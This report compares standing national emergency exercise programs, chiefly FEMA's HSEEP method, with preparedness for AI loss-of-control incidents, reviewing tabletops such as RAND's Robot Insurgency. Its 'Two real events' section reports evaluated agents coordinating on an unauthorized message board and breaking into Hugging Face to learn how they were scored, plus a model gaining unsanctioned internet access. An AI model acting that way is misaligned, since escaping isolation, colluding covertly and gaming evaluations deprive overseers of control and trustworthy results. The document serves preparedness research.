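# National Exercise Programs as a Model for AI Loss-of-Control Preparedness

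## What is a standing national exercise program?

An emergency exercise is a rehearsal for a disaster. The people who would have to deal with a hurricane, a terrorist attack or a long power cut respond to an invented one, either by discussing what they would do or by doing it. Evaluators take notes, and someone then writes a report on what went badly and what should change. Exercises matter most for events that are too rare for responders to learn from experience. Few public health officers will ever face a smallpox outbreak, for example, and those who do will not have handled one before.

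A standing exercise program is a series of exercises that a government or an industry repeats under a lasting mandate, with an owner, a schedule, a common method and follow-up. In the United States, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the National Exercise Program and every two years stages a National Level Exercise with thousands of participants from federal agencies, states, localities and companies. The current one began in April 2026 and will end in 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026) describes its scenario as damage to critical infrastructure from cyberattacks aided by a transnational terrorist organization.

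Some researchers want AI companies to rehearse as well, in case an AI system escapes human control. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) urged developers to write clear protocols for escalating an alarm and to hold regular training exercises to make sure they work. Whether existing emergency programs are a good model for this depends on what they consist of.

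### Seven types of exercise

The standard American manual, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), defines an exercise broadly, as any event "delivered through discussion or action" that helps an organization write its plans, check them or build the skills to carry them out. The definition covers seven types of exercise, four based on discussion and three on action.

| Type | Form | What happens |
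|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Discussion | Presenters explain plans, authorities or strategies to an audience that mostly listens |
| Workshop | Discussion | Participants produce something together, such as a procedure or a mutual aid agreement |
| Tabletop exercise | Discussion | Participants talk through their decisions in a simulated emergency |
| Game | Discussion | Players, often in rival teams, make decisions under set rules and explore the consequences |
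| Drill | Action | One organization practices one function, such as evacuating a building |
| Functional exercise | Action | Managers and their staff run a response in real time, but people and equipment usually move only on paper |
| Full-scale exercise | Action | Several organizations deploy people and equipment as they would in a real emergency |

In a basic tabletop exercise, the situation stays fixed while players work through a list of problems. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* explains that in a more advanced tabletop, new messages keep changing the situation, arriving by written note, video or simulated telephone call. Planners call these messages injects. Each one gives players information about the scenario at a planned moment and prompts a decision. Functional and full-scale exercises use long, timed lists of injects.

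The types also differ in how much commitment they require from participants. FEMA's *Continuum of Exercises* places seminars at the low end and full-scale exercises at the high end, with planning and training time increasing in between. HSEEP recommends that a program grow more complex over several years, with each exercise building on the one before, but it does not require programs to use the types in order.

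### Purposes that pull against each other

Emergency planners do not quite agree on what exercises are for. Britain's Emergency Planning College (2016) puts testing first and treats skill development as a possible extra. The Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024), which the same college helped write, lists training first in its definition of an exercise. Older UK government guidance on keeping organizations running through a disruption gives training and testing equal weight and adds validation, which means checking whether existing arrangements could be improved. In *Preparedness Exercises 2.0*, Jackson and McKay (2011) drew five purposes from the literature: planning, coordination between agencies, public education, training and evaluation.

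The most important uses of exercises in a national program are to train people in a role before they need to perform it, to test plans, and to test whether organizations that seldom meet can pass information and decisions to one another. This last use tends to reveal unexpected problems. *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (Dausey, Buehler and Lurie, 2007) describes exercises with American health departments in which nobody was sure who should carry laboratory samples to the laboratory. In a few places it was the police, who did not know they had this responsibility.

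A single event rarely does all three jobs well. For example, when the facilitator, the person who guides a tabletop exercise, prompts the players, they learn more but are harder to evaluate. If the facilitator asks whether anyone has told the state health department, and the players then tell it, the evaluator can't know whether they would have thought of it themselves. Facilitators' roles varied across the 31 tabletops that Dausey and colleagues ran between 2003 and 2006. Some only introduced the scenario and read out updates, while others led the discussion and asked the players questions.

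Realism raises a similar problem. A planner who wants a clear lesson may leave out the contradictory reports that fill a real emergency. Jackson and McKay point out that such an exercise cannot reveal an important kind of failure, in which commanders act on wrong information. If planners use an inject to tell players that their radios are dead, evaluators can see how well the players improvise, but not how often the radios would fail in practice. A scenario far beyond the responders' capacity will expose weak points quickly, but it won't show how the same people would cope with something smaller.

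Whom an exercise is for also matters. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* reviewed 13 studies and identified four whose exercises tested links between agencies. Those four prioritized agency roles, written agreements and after-action reviews over the immediate training of individuals.

The purposes of an exercise can also conflict over candor. HSEEP recommends telling tabletop players that they are making decisions in a no-fault environment, and the Cabinet Office warns that an exercise which shows a perfect plan was probably a wasted opportunity. But officials who have invited journalists to watch, as the public education purpose would suggest, may well want the exercise to show a perfect plan. The Cabinet Office's remedy for all these conflicts is to settle the question "what is the exercise for?" before any other.

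Even an exercise with a single clear purpose yields limited evidence. Jackson and McKay treat it as roughly one observation of a response system whose failures occur intermittently, by chance. If a breakdown occurs in one response out of four, a single realistic exercise has a 75 percent chance of missing it, while eight independent exercises have about a 10 percent chance of all missing it. Jackson and McKay therefore propose measuring readiness through a whole program, which can pool the results of many exercises and real incidents and look for recurring failures.

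### What makes a program standing

National exercises need a lasting mandate to recur regularly, and early U.S. mandates did not provide one. A 1996 law ordered annual exercises for chemical and biological attacks, but only for five years. In 1998 a Senate committee directed the government to hold one exercise with its senior officials, which led to TOPOFF (for Top Officials), a series of four counterterrorism exercises between 2000 and 2007. In 2006, after Hurricane Katrina, Congress created a lasting obligation by requiring the head of FEMA to hold national exercises "periodically, but not less than biennially", as FEMA quotes the law.

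A mandated exercise program needs a body responsible for running it, but that body need not control every decision. FEMA administers the National Level Exercise but does not pick its subject directly. That choice is often guided by strategic priorities from the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, which consists of the president's senior security advisers. In Britain, the Cabinet Office directs and coordinates the National Exercising Programme, which has three tiers. The top tier involves the government's central crisis machinery, individual departments handle the middle tier, and local authorities or emergency services usually lead the lowest.

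The owner needs money and people, and HSEEP treats budgeting and staffing as part of managing a program. According to FEMA's *About the National Exercise Program*, the agency offers states, localities, tribes and territories free help with designing, running and evaluating their own exercises, and takes applications once a year. The same page describes the program as a four-year cycle. This lets planners build one exercise on another, and it can also help a program continue after a disrupted year. In 2020 FEMA cancelled most of its National Level Exercise because the agency was occupied with COVID-19. The next one went ahead two years later, with an earthquake scenario in the Pacific Northwest.

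The remaining elements of a standing program are a shared method and follow-up. When every exercise uses the same method (HSEEP in the United States), evaluators in different places can compare their observations. These go into an after-action report, which explains what happened, why, and what should change. Each change then becomes a corrective action, a specific task with a deadline and a named organization responsible for it. The American program still uses these documents. In June 2026, FEMA (2026) sought to extend its authority to collect after-action reports, improvement plans and multi-year preparedness plans from participants.

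A standing program differs from a wargame that a think tank runs once. For a single wargame, the organizers choose the scenario, invite whoever is willing to come and publish a report. That can work very well for exploring choices or drawing influential people's attention to a neglected problem. But no agency has to respond to the report, and without a second round under the same rules nobody can tell whether the players have improved. Even a much larger effort can have trouble measuring improvement. Dausey and colleagues held 31 exercises but never returned to the same health department. They had the strong impression that departments did better in the later years, but they could not determine why from exercises designed this way.

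### AI loss of control and its responders

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as a case where nobody controls a general-purpose AI system any longer and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". General-purpose systems can take on many kinds of task, and include the models behind today's chatbots and software agents. A chatbot that threatens a user does not meet this definition, because the company can still switch it off.

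*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a wider definition that also includes cases in which people passively cede control to AI. The International AI Safety Report sets these cases aside and focuses on systems that actively undermine control. The narrower definition is more practical for exercises, because a gradual slide into dependence has no clear start and no moment when someone must act.

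Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the Report's definition and splits it at the word "or". If regaining control is impossible, there is no response left to plan, and the only useful work is to make such a situation less likely beforehand. If it is extremely costly, responders need plans, and plans are what exercises test. He divides these recoverable cases again. An adversarial system works against the people trying to contain it, so they need a ladder of increasingly severe measures. Accidental cases, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for anyone to supervise, call for automatic circuit breakers of the sort that halt a stock market. (His accidental category also takes in long-term overdependence on AI, which sits awkwardly with the definition he starts from.)

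Experts disagree widely about how likely AI loss of control is, and some consider it implausible. The International AI Safety Report still concludes that managing the risk could take substantial preparation.

Most of the organizations that would have to act are private. The developer would probably act first, because detection currently relies on developers' own monitoring and on tests before release, as Somani and colleagues note. If the system were running on rented machines, the cloud provider would have to find and stop it. Gruetzemacher lists what an advanced AI system would need to keep operating worldwide: data centers, networks, electric power, factories and autonomous robots. Network operators and power companies might therefore be asked to cut off service, severely disrupting everyone else who depends on them. Measures that severe would need a government's authority, and stopping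 a system spread across borders would need several governments to act together. The public body that would take the lead varies by country. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that South Korea's AI Safety Institute has loss of control within its mandate, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation focuses mainly on other risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

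### Programs for comparison

The US National Exercise Program is the main case for comparison because it combines a permanent legal mandate with a published method and covers almost any kind of disaster. Its predecessor, TOPOFF, is also a useful comparison because every scenario involved terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Senior officials therefore had to make decisions against a deliberate adversary, as they might with a hostile AI system. The published accounts of TOPOFF are especially important as evidence because the government does not release the results of recent National Level Exercises.

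Two industries show how a program can bind private companies. Federal officials grade the emergency exercises at American nuclear power plants, which makes the plants a good case for studying how outside evaluation affects an exercise. The electricity industry runs a large exercise called GridEx, in which companies have to practice together without revealing their weaknesses. Electric utilities might also be among the responders to an AI emergency. The United Kingdom is a second example of a national government's program. Its system is more centralized than the American one, and it has been rebuilding its program since the COVID-19 pandemic.

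## Which AI loss-of-control exercises have been held so far?

In spring 2025 two American research organizations, RAND and the Institute for Security and Technology, ran exercises in which an AI system had escaped human control, or might have. Governments have mostly rehearsed other AI emergencies, in which people attack an AI system or use one to attack something else. In those cases the police can look for the attackers, but when a system acts on its own, responders have to find the machines it is running on and stop it there.

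### RAND's "Robot Insurgency"

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Each run was a two-hour tabletop exercise that required no preparation. Players acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

The players first learn that a cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who launched it. After the players debate what to tell the president, the game jumps forward a week. AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, turn out to have launched the attack on their own. They have spread through networks worldwide and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goal.

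In all four runs, the players argued about who was responsible, because the best U.S. responses to different culprits ruled each other out. If China had launched the attack, players considered it an act of war and wanted to preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI system was responsible, they wanted China to help lock down networks quickly. A few measures made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised.

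Players in every run also wanted to shut down the systems at risk, but doubted that the government could. They did not know which machines were most vulnerable or what to disconnect first, and they would have needed the manufacturers' cooperation. By the second turn, they were looking for ways to attack the agents themselves. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications networks needed to coordinate a response. Two groups could not agree on what to ask of the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

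Players wanted a response plan written before the crisis, and said that the United States had not done the thinking to produce one.

The RAND game produced a useful list of problems, but it is weaker evidence of how a real government would perform. Of the 50 people who played, 33 were analysts from RAND or other research organizations, and only 17 were current or former officials. One group of 12 included a single government staff member and no one who had been a principal. Everyone played a senior official, so nobody represented an AI developer, a cloud provider or a power company. The game showed that officials would want these companies' help, but not whether the companies could give it. Notetakers recorded the issues, capabilities and plans that came up, but did not compare players' decisions with a standard set in advance. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs.

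A short, flexible game with varied players was a sensible way for Smith and colleagues to explore a poorly understood problem. The scenario's severity is a greater limitation than the game's format, because many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second turn.

Robot Insurgency is part of a much larger series. RAND's research center on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at every intellectual task, has run "hundreds" of simulations, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, and many concern other dangers. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in a later *Infinite Potential* report, describe ten exercises using a scenario called Viral Uplift, in which 119 participants faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Smith and colleagues plan to run Robot Insurgency again and give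 players some of the capabilities they lacked. For example, players might be able to trace the attack quickly, which would show whether doing so helps them.

### A suspected escape at an AI company

The other loss-of-control exercise began at an earlier stage of a crisis, when officials could not yet tell whether any AI had escaped. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation held on April 8, 2025, at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. Participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. They then received signs of foreign interference and hints that China might have achieved AGI. The participants represented bodies such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government, and had to decide what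 to believe and how to respond with incomplete information.

The organizers concluded that current crisis response methods may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI emergencies. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the contingencies and doubted that anyone could write a comprehensive one. RAND's players had complained of the same gap. The institute said the results would inform the next phase of its research on human oversight of AI. It published a short account with broad conclusions and did not assign anyone to make corrections.

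### Attacks on AI systems and misuse of them

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held two tabletop exercises in 2024 on security incidents involving AI systems, and got further than the research organizations in turning an exercise into a plan. Akin's *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* dates the first to June 13, 2024. It took place at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* reports that it lasted four hours and brought together more than 50 experts from government and industry, including people from OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services. CISA did not disclose the simulated incident at the time. A CISA official told Axios that the exercise had helped the agency and the companies work out whom to call at each other's organizations when something goes wrong. This is a modest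 result, but people responding to a loss of control would also need those contacts.

CISA used what it learned to draft a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents. The second exercise tested the draft with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were adopting AI, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA published the final version in January 2025 as the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. The playbook is voluntary, and it covers cybersecurity rather than an AI system acting against its operators. Still, drafting a procedure after one exercise, testing it in another and then publishing it is roughly how a standing program is supposed to work.

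In Europe, senior officials have practiced for criminal misuse of AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a government-backed developer, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone could download and run, so pressuring the first developer no longer helped.

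Two of the findings probably carry over to loss of control. Participants had no agreed threshold for calling an AI incident a national crisis, and debated what they were facing when they might have been responding to it. They also had no independent way to assess the model, so they depended on what its developer chose to tell them. That would be at least as much of a problem if the developer had lost control of the model and was reluctant to admit it.

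Other government efforts in 2026 were less closely related to loss of control. In April, the US Army brought 14 cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon for a half-day tabletop exercise aimed at speeding up the use of AI agents for cyber defense (U.S. Army, *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, 2026). Britain's Government Office for Science published five scenarios of the future of AI as a tool for testing policies (Aldane, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, 2026). In October, finance ministers from the G7 group of large economies announced plans for tabletop exercises on AI risks to the financial system, but they had set no date when EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) appeared. *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026)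 says the exercises will cover AI cyberattacks on banks.

### How many countries are prepared to exercise?

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, used public information up to August 31, 2026, to compare how ready 24 countries were to govern advanced AI. About two-thirds had fairly stable arrangements for monitoring risks. Only around 40 percent had them for emergency response and for reviewing incidents afterwards. Fewer than 30 percent, or at most seven countries, had them for cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises.

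The last figure combines exercises with two other activities, so it doesn't show how many countries hold AI exercises. It also covers every kind of advanced AI risk and would exclude anything done in secret. Still, it suggests that countries have made more progress in watching for AI emergencies than in practicing a joint response to them.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need monitoring and prevention. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for companies that provide generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and set out measures for four phases, from prevention to recovery. The same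 committee's AI safety framework includes preventing loss of control as a principle.

Officials in the European and American exercises lacked a severity scale and a written procedure, both of which an exercise can test. But Zhang and colleagues consider China's preparations for catastrophic AI risks underdeveloped. They think existing rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems.

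### The developers' private exercises, and an objection

The companies most likely to face a loss of control first have also been rehearsing, although few details are public. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through the aftermath of an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. It might start with a group of agents escaping from a company's internal tests, or with someone misusing a public model. According to Curi, the planning focused on the political reaction and educating members of Congress. An OpenAI spokesperson said that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" without treating them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

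Planning for angry legislators won't help anyone stop an AI system that is out of control. The companies may well also rehearse containment, or the alarm procedures that Somani and colleagues wanted them to practice, but the public can't tell whether they do.

Five days after Curi's article, Lawson objected in *The Day After 2* (2026) that AI companies were reusing a thirty-year-old script from cybersecurity policy, in which catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards unless the scenario frightens it into acting sooner. Journalists, he argues, then treat the rehearsals as evidence that the threat is real because important people take part. He traces the "day after" label to a 1983 television film about nuclear war and a RAND method from the 1990s. One RAND game from that decade featured devastating Iranian cyberattacks, but Lawson writes that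 in the current war between the United States and Iran, cyberattacks have been the least effective of Iran's responses. In *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* (2026), he also argues that tales of technological doom helped distract the United States from Islamist terrorism in the late 1990s.

The criticism applies to more than the companies, because Robot Insurgency uses the same RAND method. RAND has no AI model to sell, but donors with a long-standing interest in AI risk, including Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, help to fund the center behind the games. (RAND states that donors have no influence on its findings.)

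Lawson accepts that contingency planning is important and that some wargaming is serious research, and RAND's defense starts from the same point. Girven, who works on the games, had earlier described their goal as "not prediction but preparedness". On this view, an exercise can be worthwhile even if its scenario never happens, as long as it exposes weaknesses that would matter in other emergencies. CISA's missing contacts and the European officials' dependence on a developer's word were both weaknesses whatever the scenario.

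This seems right, but it only defends exercises that uncover faults an organization then has to fix. In those exercises, the scenario is a way to find faults and needn't be a forecast. If nobody has to fix anything, the frightening story may be the main thing left, and Lawson's description fits rather well.

### Two real events

In July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, the AI agents being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the evaluator METR (2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

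The event was far smaller than the Robot Insurgency scenario, and it probably does not meet the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control. Its small size is useful to exercise planners, though. A tabletop could begin with a security team at an outside company that notices an intruder and has no reason to suspect another organization's AI test. The exercise could examine how that team would discover whose agents they were and whom it would call. It could also examine who at the developer could tell that hundreds of agents were working together, and who would have the authority to stop them all. RAND's players faced the same problem of attribution, but with a world war at stake.

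The problem extends to government too. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, reported an "unsanctioned incident" involving models from Anthropic and OpenAI during its own cyber testing. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) quotes the institute calling the behavior "novel and potentially deceptive". An AI emergency might therefore start at a public body that would advise the government on how to handle it.

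In the second event, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI (2026) describes the changes it made in *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI now runs its most advanced training without a live internet connection, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

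Those 35 seconds start when someone gives the order. Before that, a person or a monitoring system has to detect a problem, and someone with authority has to agree to interrupt very expensive work for what may be a false alarm. An exercise could time these steps, at night or with the usual decision-maker on a plane. It could also explore what happens when the halt isn't enough because a system has already copied itself to machines that OpenAI doesn't control. The company would then need the cloud providers, network operators and governments described earlier, and they may never have practiced together.

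### What a standing program would add

Several parts of a standing program already exist, but they are spread across these efforts. RAND has a repeatable format and publishes after-action reports, but no government agency has to act on them. CISA had government authority, the participation of the companies and a procedure that its exercises could improve, but those exercises were about cybersecurity. The developers have the staff and systems that a real response would depend on, but they choose their own scenarios and keep the results to themselves.

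None of these exercises took place under a law requiring regular practice for AI loss of control. They did not share a method, so nobody can compare the RAND players' performance with that of the officials in Germany or France. RAND and the Institute for Security and Technology identified gaps but did not turn them into corrective actions.

The exercises were also all discussions. Players said they would isolate a data center or shut down a fleet of vehicles, but they didn't have to reach the operator at night, prove that the order was genuine, or wait to see whether the machines stopped.

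## How does the US method design and grade an exercise?

The American method divides an exercise into many small decisions, each with its own meeting or document. HSEEP arranges them in a cycle of managing a program, designing an exercise, running it, evaluating it and planning improvements. The current edition is dated January 2020, and FEMA released it that February, according to its *NIMS Alert 03-20* (2020). FEMA reviews the manual every six years or as needed, so a review was due in 2026. FEMA's June 2026 notice seeking to keep collecting exercise documents did not mention a new edition.

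HSEEP encourages planners to adapt the method to their needs, but some FEMA grants require recipients to submit standard forms. FEMA expects 253 state, local and tribal governments to submit a total of 471 forms a year. It estimates that this work takes 14,458 hours, or about 31 hours per form.

To see how the steps fit together, suppose a city wants to know whether it can warn residents about a chlorine leak. The city and its figures are invented, except for the 15-minute time limit, which comes from a sample objective in HSEEP.

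### Priorities and the multi-year plan

Senior leaders, such as a mayor or an agency head, set the priorities. Program managers then hold a workshop with responders, businesses and community groups. They consider local hazards, weaknesses found in past exercises and real emergencies, newly bought equipment, and grant conditions. The workshop produces an Integrated Preparedness Plan, which schedules several years of planning, training and exercises. Having one schedule for everyone helps to avoid overloading the same few people.

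The imaginary city has bought a new alert system, so its leaders make public warning a priority. In the first year, a seminar introduces the system and a tabletop exercise checks whether the written procedure makes sense. In the second year, dispatchers practice sending a message in a drill, and then dispatchers, fire commanders and city hall run a warning in real time in a functional exercise. A full-scale exercise in the third year adds fire crews in protective suits and actors playing casualties.

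If the city rewrote its procedure halfway through, it might sensibly go back to a seminar. The Office for Domestic Preparedness' *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program, Volume II* (October 2003), an early version of the method, makes this point. It also advises organizations to fix known problems before they test the same task again, since they would otherwise pay for an exercise to learn something they already knew.

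### Five planning meetings

The planning team for the functional exercise includes people from each participating organization. These planners normally do not take part as players, because they know what is going to happen. HSEEP describes five planning meetings, although not every exercise needs them all and small exercises can combine the first two.

| Meeting | What the planners decide | In the chlorine exercise |
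|---|---|---|
| Concept and objectives | Scope, proposed objectives, date, and who will take part | Test public warning for three hours on a weekday morning |
| Initial planning | Refined objectives, performance targets, tasks to evaluate, and the main features of the scenario | Set a 15-minute limit and choose a leak at a water treatment plant |
| Midterm planning | Details and timeline of the scenario, and changes to draft documents | Settle the wind direction and the area at risk |
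| Master scenario events list | Which messages players will receive, when and from whom, and how they should respond | Write the plant operator's telephone call |
| Final planning | Approval of all documents and arrangements, with no major changes afterwards | Approve the script and confirm where evaluators will stand |

FEMA's *National Exercise Division 2025 Exercise Support Round* (2024) offers local governments help with the same five meetings. Applicants have to document the plans or corrective actions their exercise will validate, which should discourage them from holding an exercise for its own sake.

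Planners choose the objectives before they write the scenario. Starting with an exciting scenario could easily leave them with no way to tell whether the exercise went well. Under HSEEP, each objective should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. Planners also match each objective to a capability, usually one of the 32 core capabilities, the standard functions the United States uses to measure its preparedness. The city's objective falls under the core capability Public Information and Warning.

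The planners then need a capability target, which states what responders must do, on what scale and how fast. The city's target is to send a warning to 40,000 people downwind within 15 minutes of the first report. Planners also list critical tasks, the specific actions needed to meet the target. Here, staff must find out where the gas is heading, draft a message, get it approved and send it. Planners take critical tasks from the organization's plans and procedures or from professional standards.

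### Injects, controllers and evaluators

The Master Scenario Events List is the script of the exercise. It lists in order the injects players will receive and the actions planners expect from them. Each entry gives the time, sender, recipient, message, expected response and the objective it serves.

In the chlorine exercise, the first inject comes at 9:00, when someone playing the plant operator calls the dispatch center to report a leak. Under the script, the dispatcher should then alert the duty emergency manager. At 9:06, a simulated fire commander radios that the gas is drifting toward a school. By 9:15 the city should have sent its warning, though only to a test channel, so nobody outside the exercise mistakes it for a real warning.

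Players do their usual jobs in response to the scenario. Controllers deliver the injects, manage the pace and keep everyone safe. Some work in a simulation cell, a room from which they play the people and organizations not taking part. Evaluators watch, take notes and compare what players do with the objectives. HSEEP recommends choosing evaluators with expertise in the function they will observe and training them beforehand. But it allows one person to serve as both controller and evaluator when staff are short.

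This can cause trouble when the exercise stalls. Planners prepare contingency injects for moments when players fail to do something the rest of the exercise depends on. For example, if nobody in the city had started drafting a warning by 9:12, a controller playing a reporter could have called city hall to ask whether residents should stay indoors. Such a prompt, like a facilitator's questions in a tabletop, makes the players harder to evaluate unless someone records it. The controller who made the call might be too busy to do that.

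### From notes to a cause

Each evaluator carries an exercise evaluation guide, a form that lists the objective, the capability targets and the critical tasks, with space for notes and ratings. Planners prepare the guide early so that the scenario includes the steps evaluators need to time. Evaluators also collect logs and messages, which are more reliable than memory for working out when something happened.

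As soon as play ends, an experienced facilitator leads the players in a hotwash, HSEEP's term for a short discussion of what went well and badly. Players can fill in feedback forms and explain decisions that looked strange from outside. Controllers and evaluators then hold their own debrief to compare what they saw in different places.

The evaluators next use all these records to reconstruct what happened. HSEEP separates this step from explaining why it happened, so at first they establish only who did what, when, where and how. In the chlorine exercise, the dispatcher reached the duty manager at 9:04, and the draft warning was ready at 9:09. City hall approved it at 9:21, and it went out at 9:23. The city took 23 minutes instead of 15 to issue the warning, including 12 minutes waiting for approval.

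The evaluators look for the cause only after that, by repeatedly asking why. The warning was late because it needed approval from the communications director, who was away from her phone. No one else could approve it because the procedure did not name a deputy. It did not name one because the city had copied the procedure from its rules for press releases, which can usually wait. If the evaluators had stopped at the first answer, they might have recommended that the director carry her phone, but the city would still have had no one to approve a warning while she was on vacation.

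### The four ratings

Evaluators can sum up performance with one of four ratings. The scale appears in the form they fill in, FEMA's *Exercise Evaluation Guide Template* (2023), but not in the text of the 2020 manual. Other organizations have also adopted it. For example, it appears in the Transportation Research Board's *Exercise Evaluation Guide Template* (2026), part of a research program for airports.

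| Rating | What earns it | Chlorine example |
|---|---|---|
| P: performed without challenges | Players achieve the objective, follow plans and laws, create no extra safety risks and do not disrupt other activities | A correct warning goes out in 12 minutes |
| S: performed with some challenges | Players meet the same standard, but the evaluator sees ways to be more effective or efficient | A correct warning goes out in 14 minutes, after staff type it into three systems |
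| M: performed with major challenges | Players achieve the objective, but they disrupt other activities, create safety risks or break plans or laws | A warning goes out in 14 minutes but tells people to shelter in basements, where chlorine collects because it is heavier than air |
| U: unable to be performed | Players do not achieve the objective | A correct warning goes out in 23 minutes |

The city therefore gets a U, even though the warning was accurate and everybody received it. An M requires players to achieve the objective, and the objective included a time limit. The scale puts a correct warning that is eight minutes late below a punctual one that sends people into danger, so the letters alone are a poor guide to which failure was worse.

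On FEMA's form, evaluators rate each capability target and the core capability as a whole, but the form has no formula for combining the ratings. On the Transportation Research Board's version, they rate each critical task separately, so two evaluators who watched the same exercise could produce different sets of letter ratings just because they used different forms.

### The after-action report and improvement plan

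The evaluation team drafts an after-action report with an overview of the exercise, an analysis of each capability and a list of corrective actions. The standard template, FEMA's *After-Action Report/Improvement Plan* (2013), collects the same basic information every time so that officials can look for trends across many reports. Under HSEEP, each observation should include the issue, a brief analysis of it and its impact. The report should cover strengths as well as weaknesses.

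The draft goes to the participating organizations, whose senior leaders review and confirm the findings. Everyone then attends an after-action meeting to agree on the findings, the corrective actions, who will carry them out and by when. The agreed corrections make up the improvement plan, which is often an appendix to the report. For the chlorine exercise, the main finding and its correction might look like this:

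| Item | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Objective | Send a public warning about a chlorine leak within 15 minutes of the first report, following the city's procedure |
| Core capability | Public Information and Warning |
| Target time | 15 minutes |
| Observed time | 23 minutes |
| Rating | U |
| Cause | Only the communications director could approve warnings, and the procedure named no deputy |
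| Corrective action | Let the duty emergency manager approve warnings, and train all six duty managers to do so |
| Owner and deadline | Emergency management office, within 60 days |
| Check | Unannounced evening drill within 90 days |

The last row matters because an organization can complete a corrective action without solving the problem. HSEEP calls for a system to validate corrections, but its own sample corrective action has this weakness. In the sample, a city promises to hold a seminar to address confusion among its hazardous materials responders. The deadlines are for finishing the plans and deciding whom to invite, so the city could meet both before the seminar has taken place or reduced any confusion.

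Each organization is responsible for carrying out its own corrections and reporting on them until they are complete.

### From federal standards to local targets

The method began as a way to prepare for terrorism. DHS's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program Volume I* (2007) dates the first volume to 2002, but *ODP Information Bulletin No. 69* (Mitchell, 2003) announced its release in March 2003. The second volume followed that October with guides for evaluators, mostly about responding to a chemical attack. The Office for Domestic Preparedness wanted every jurisdiction eventually to perform the required tasks "at least at the 90 percent level". Evaluators were to judge individual tasks, then whole agencies or functions, and finally whether the community had achieved the important outcomes, such as keeping casualties low.

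Improvement planning was already part of this early method. Officials agree on an improvement plan in the sixth of the 2003 manual's eight steps and track its implementation in the eighth. DHS wrote in the preface to the 2007 edition that the fundamentals of the method, including improvement planning, had not changed, although that edition is sometimes thought to have introduced improvement planning. DHS's *HSEEP Volume III* still lists improvement planning as steps five to eight in its table of contents.

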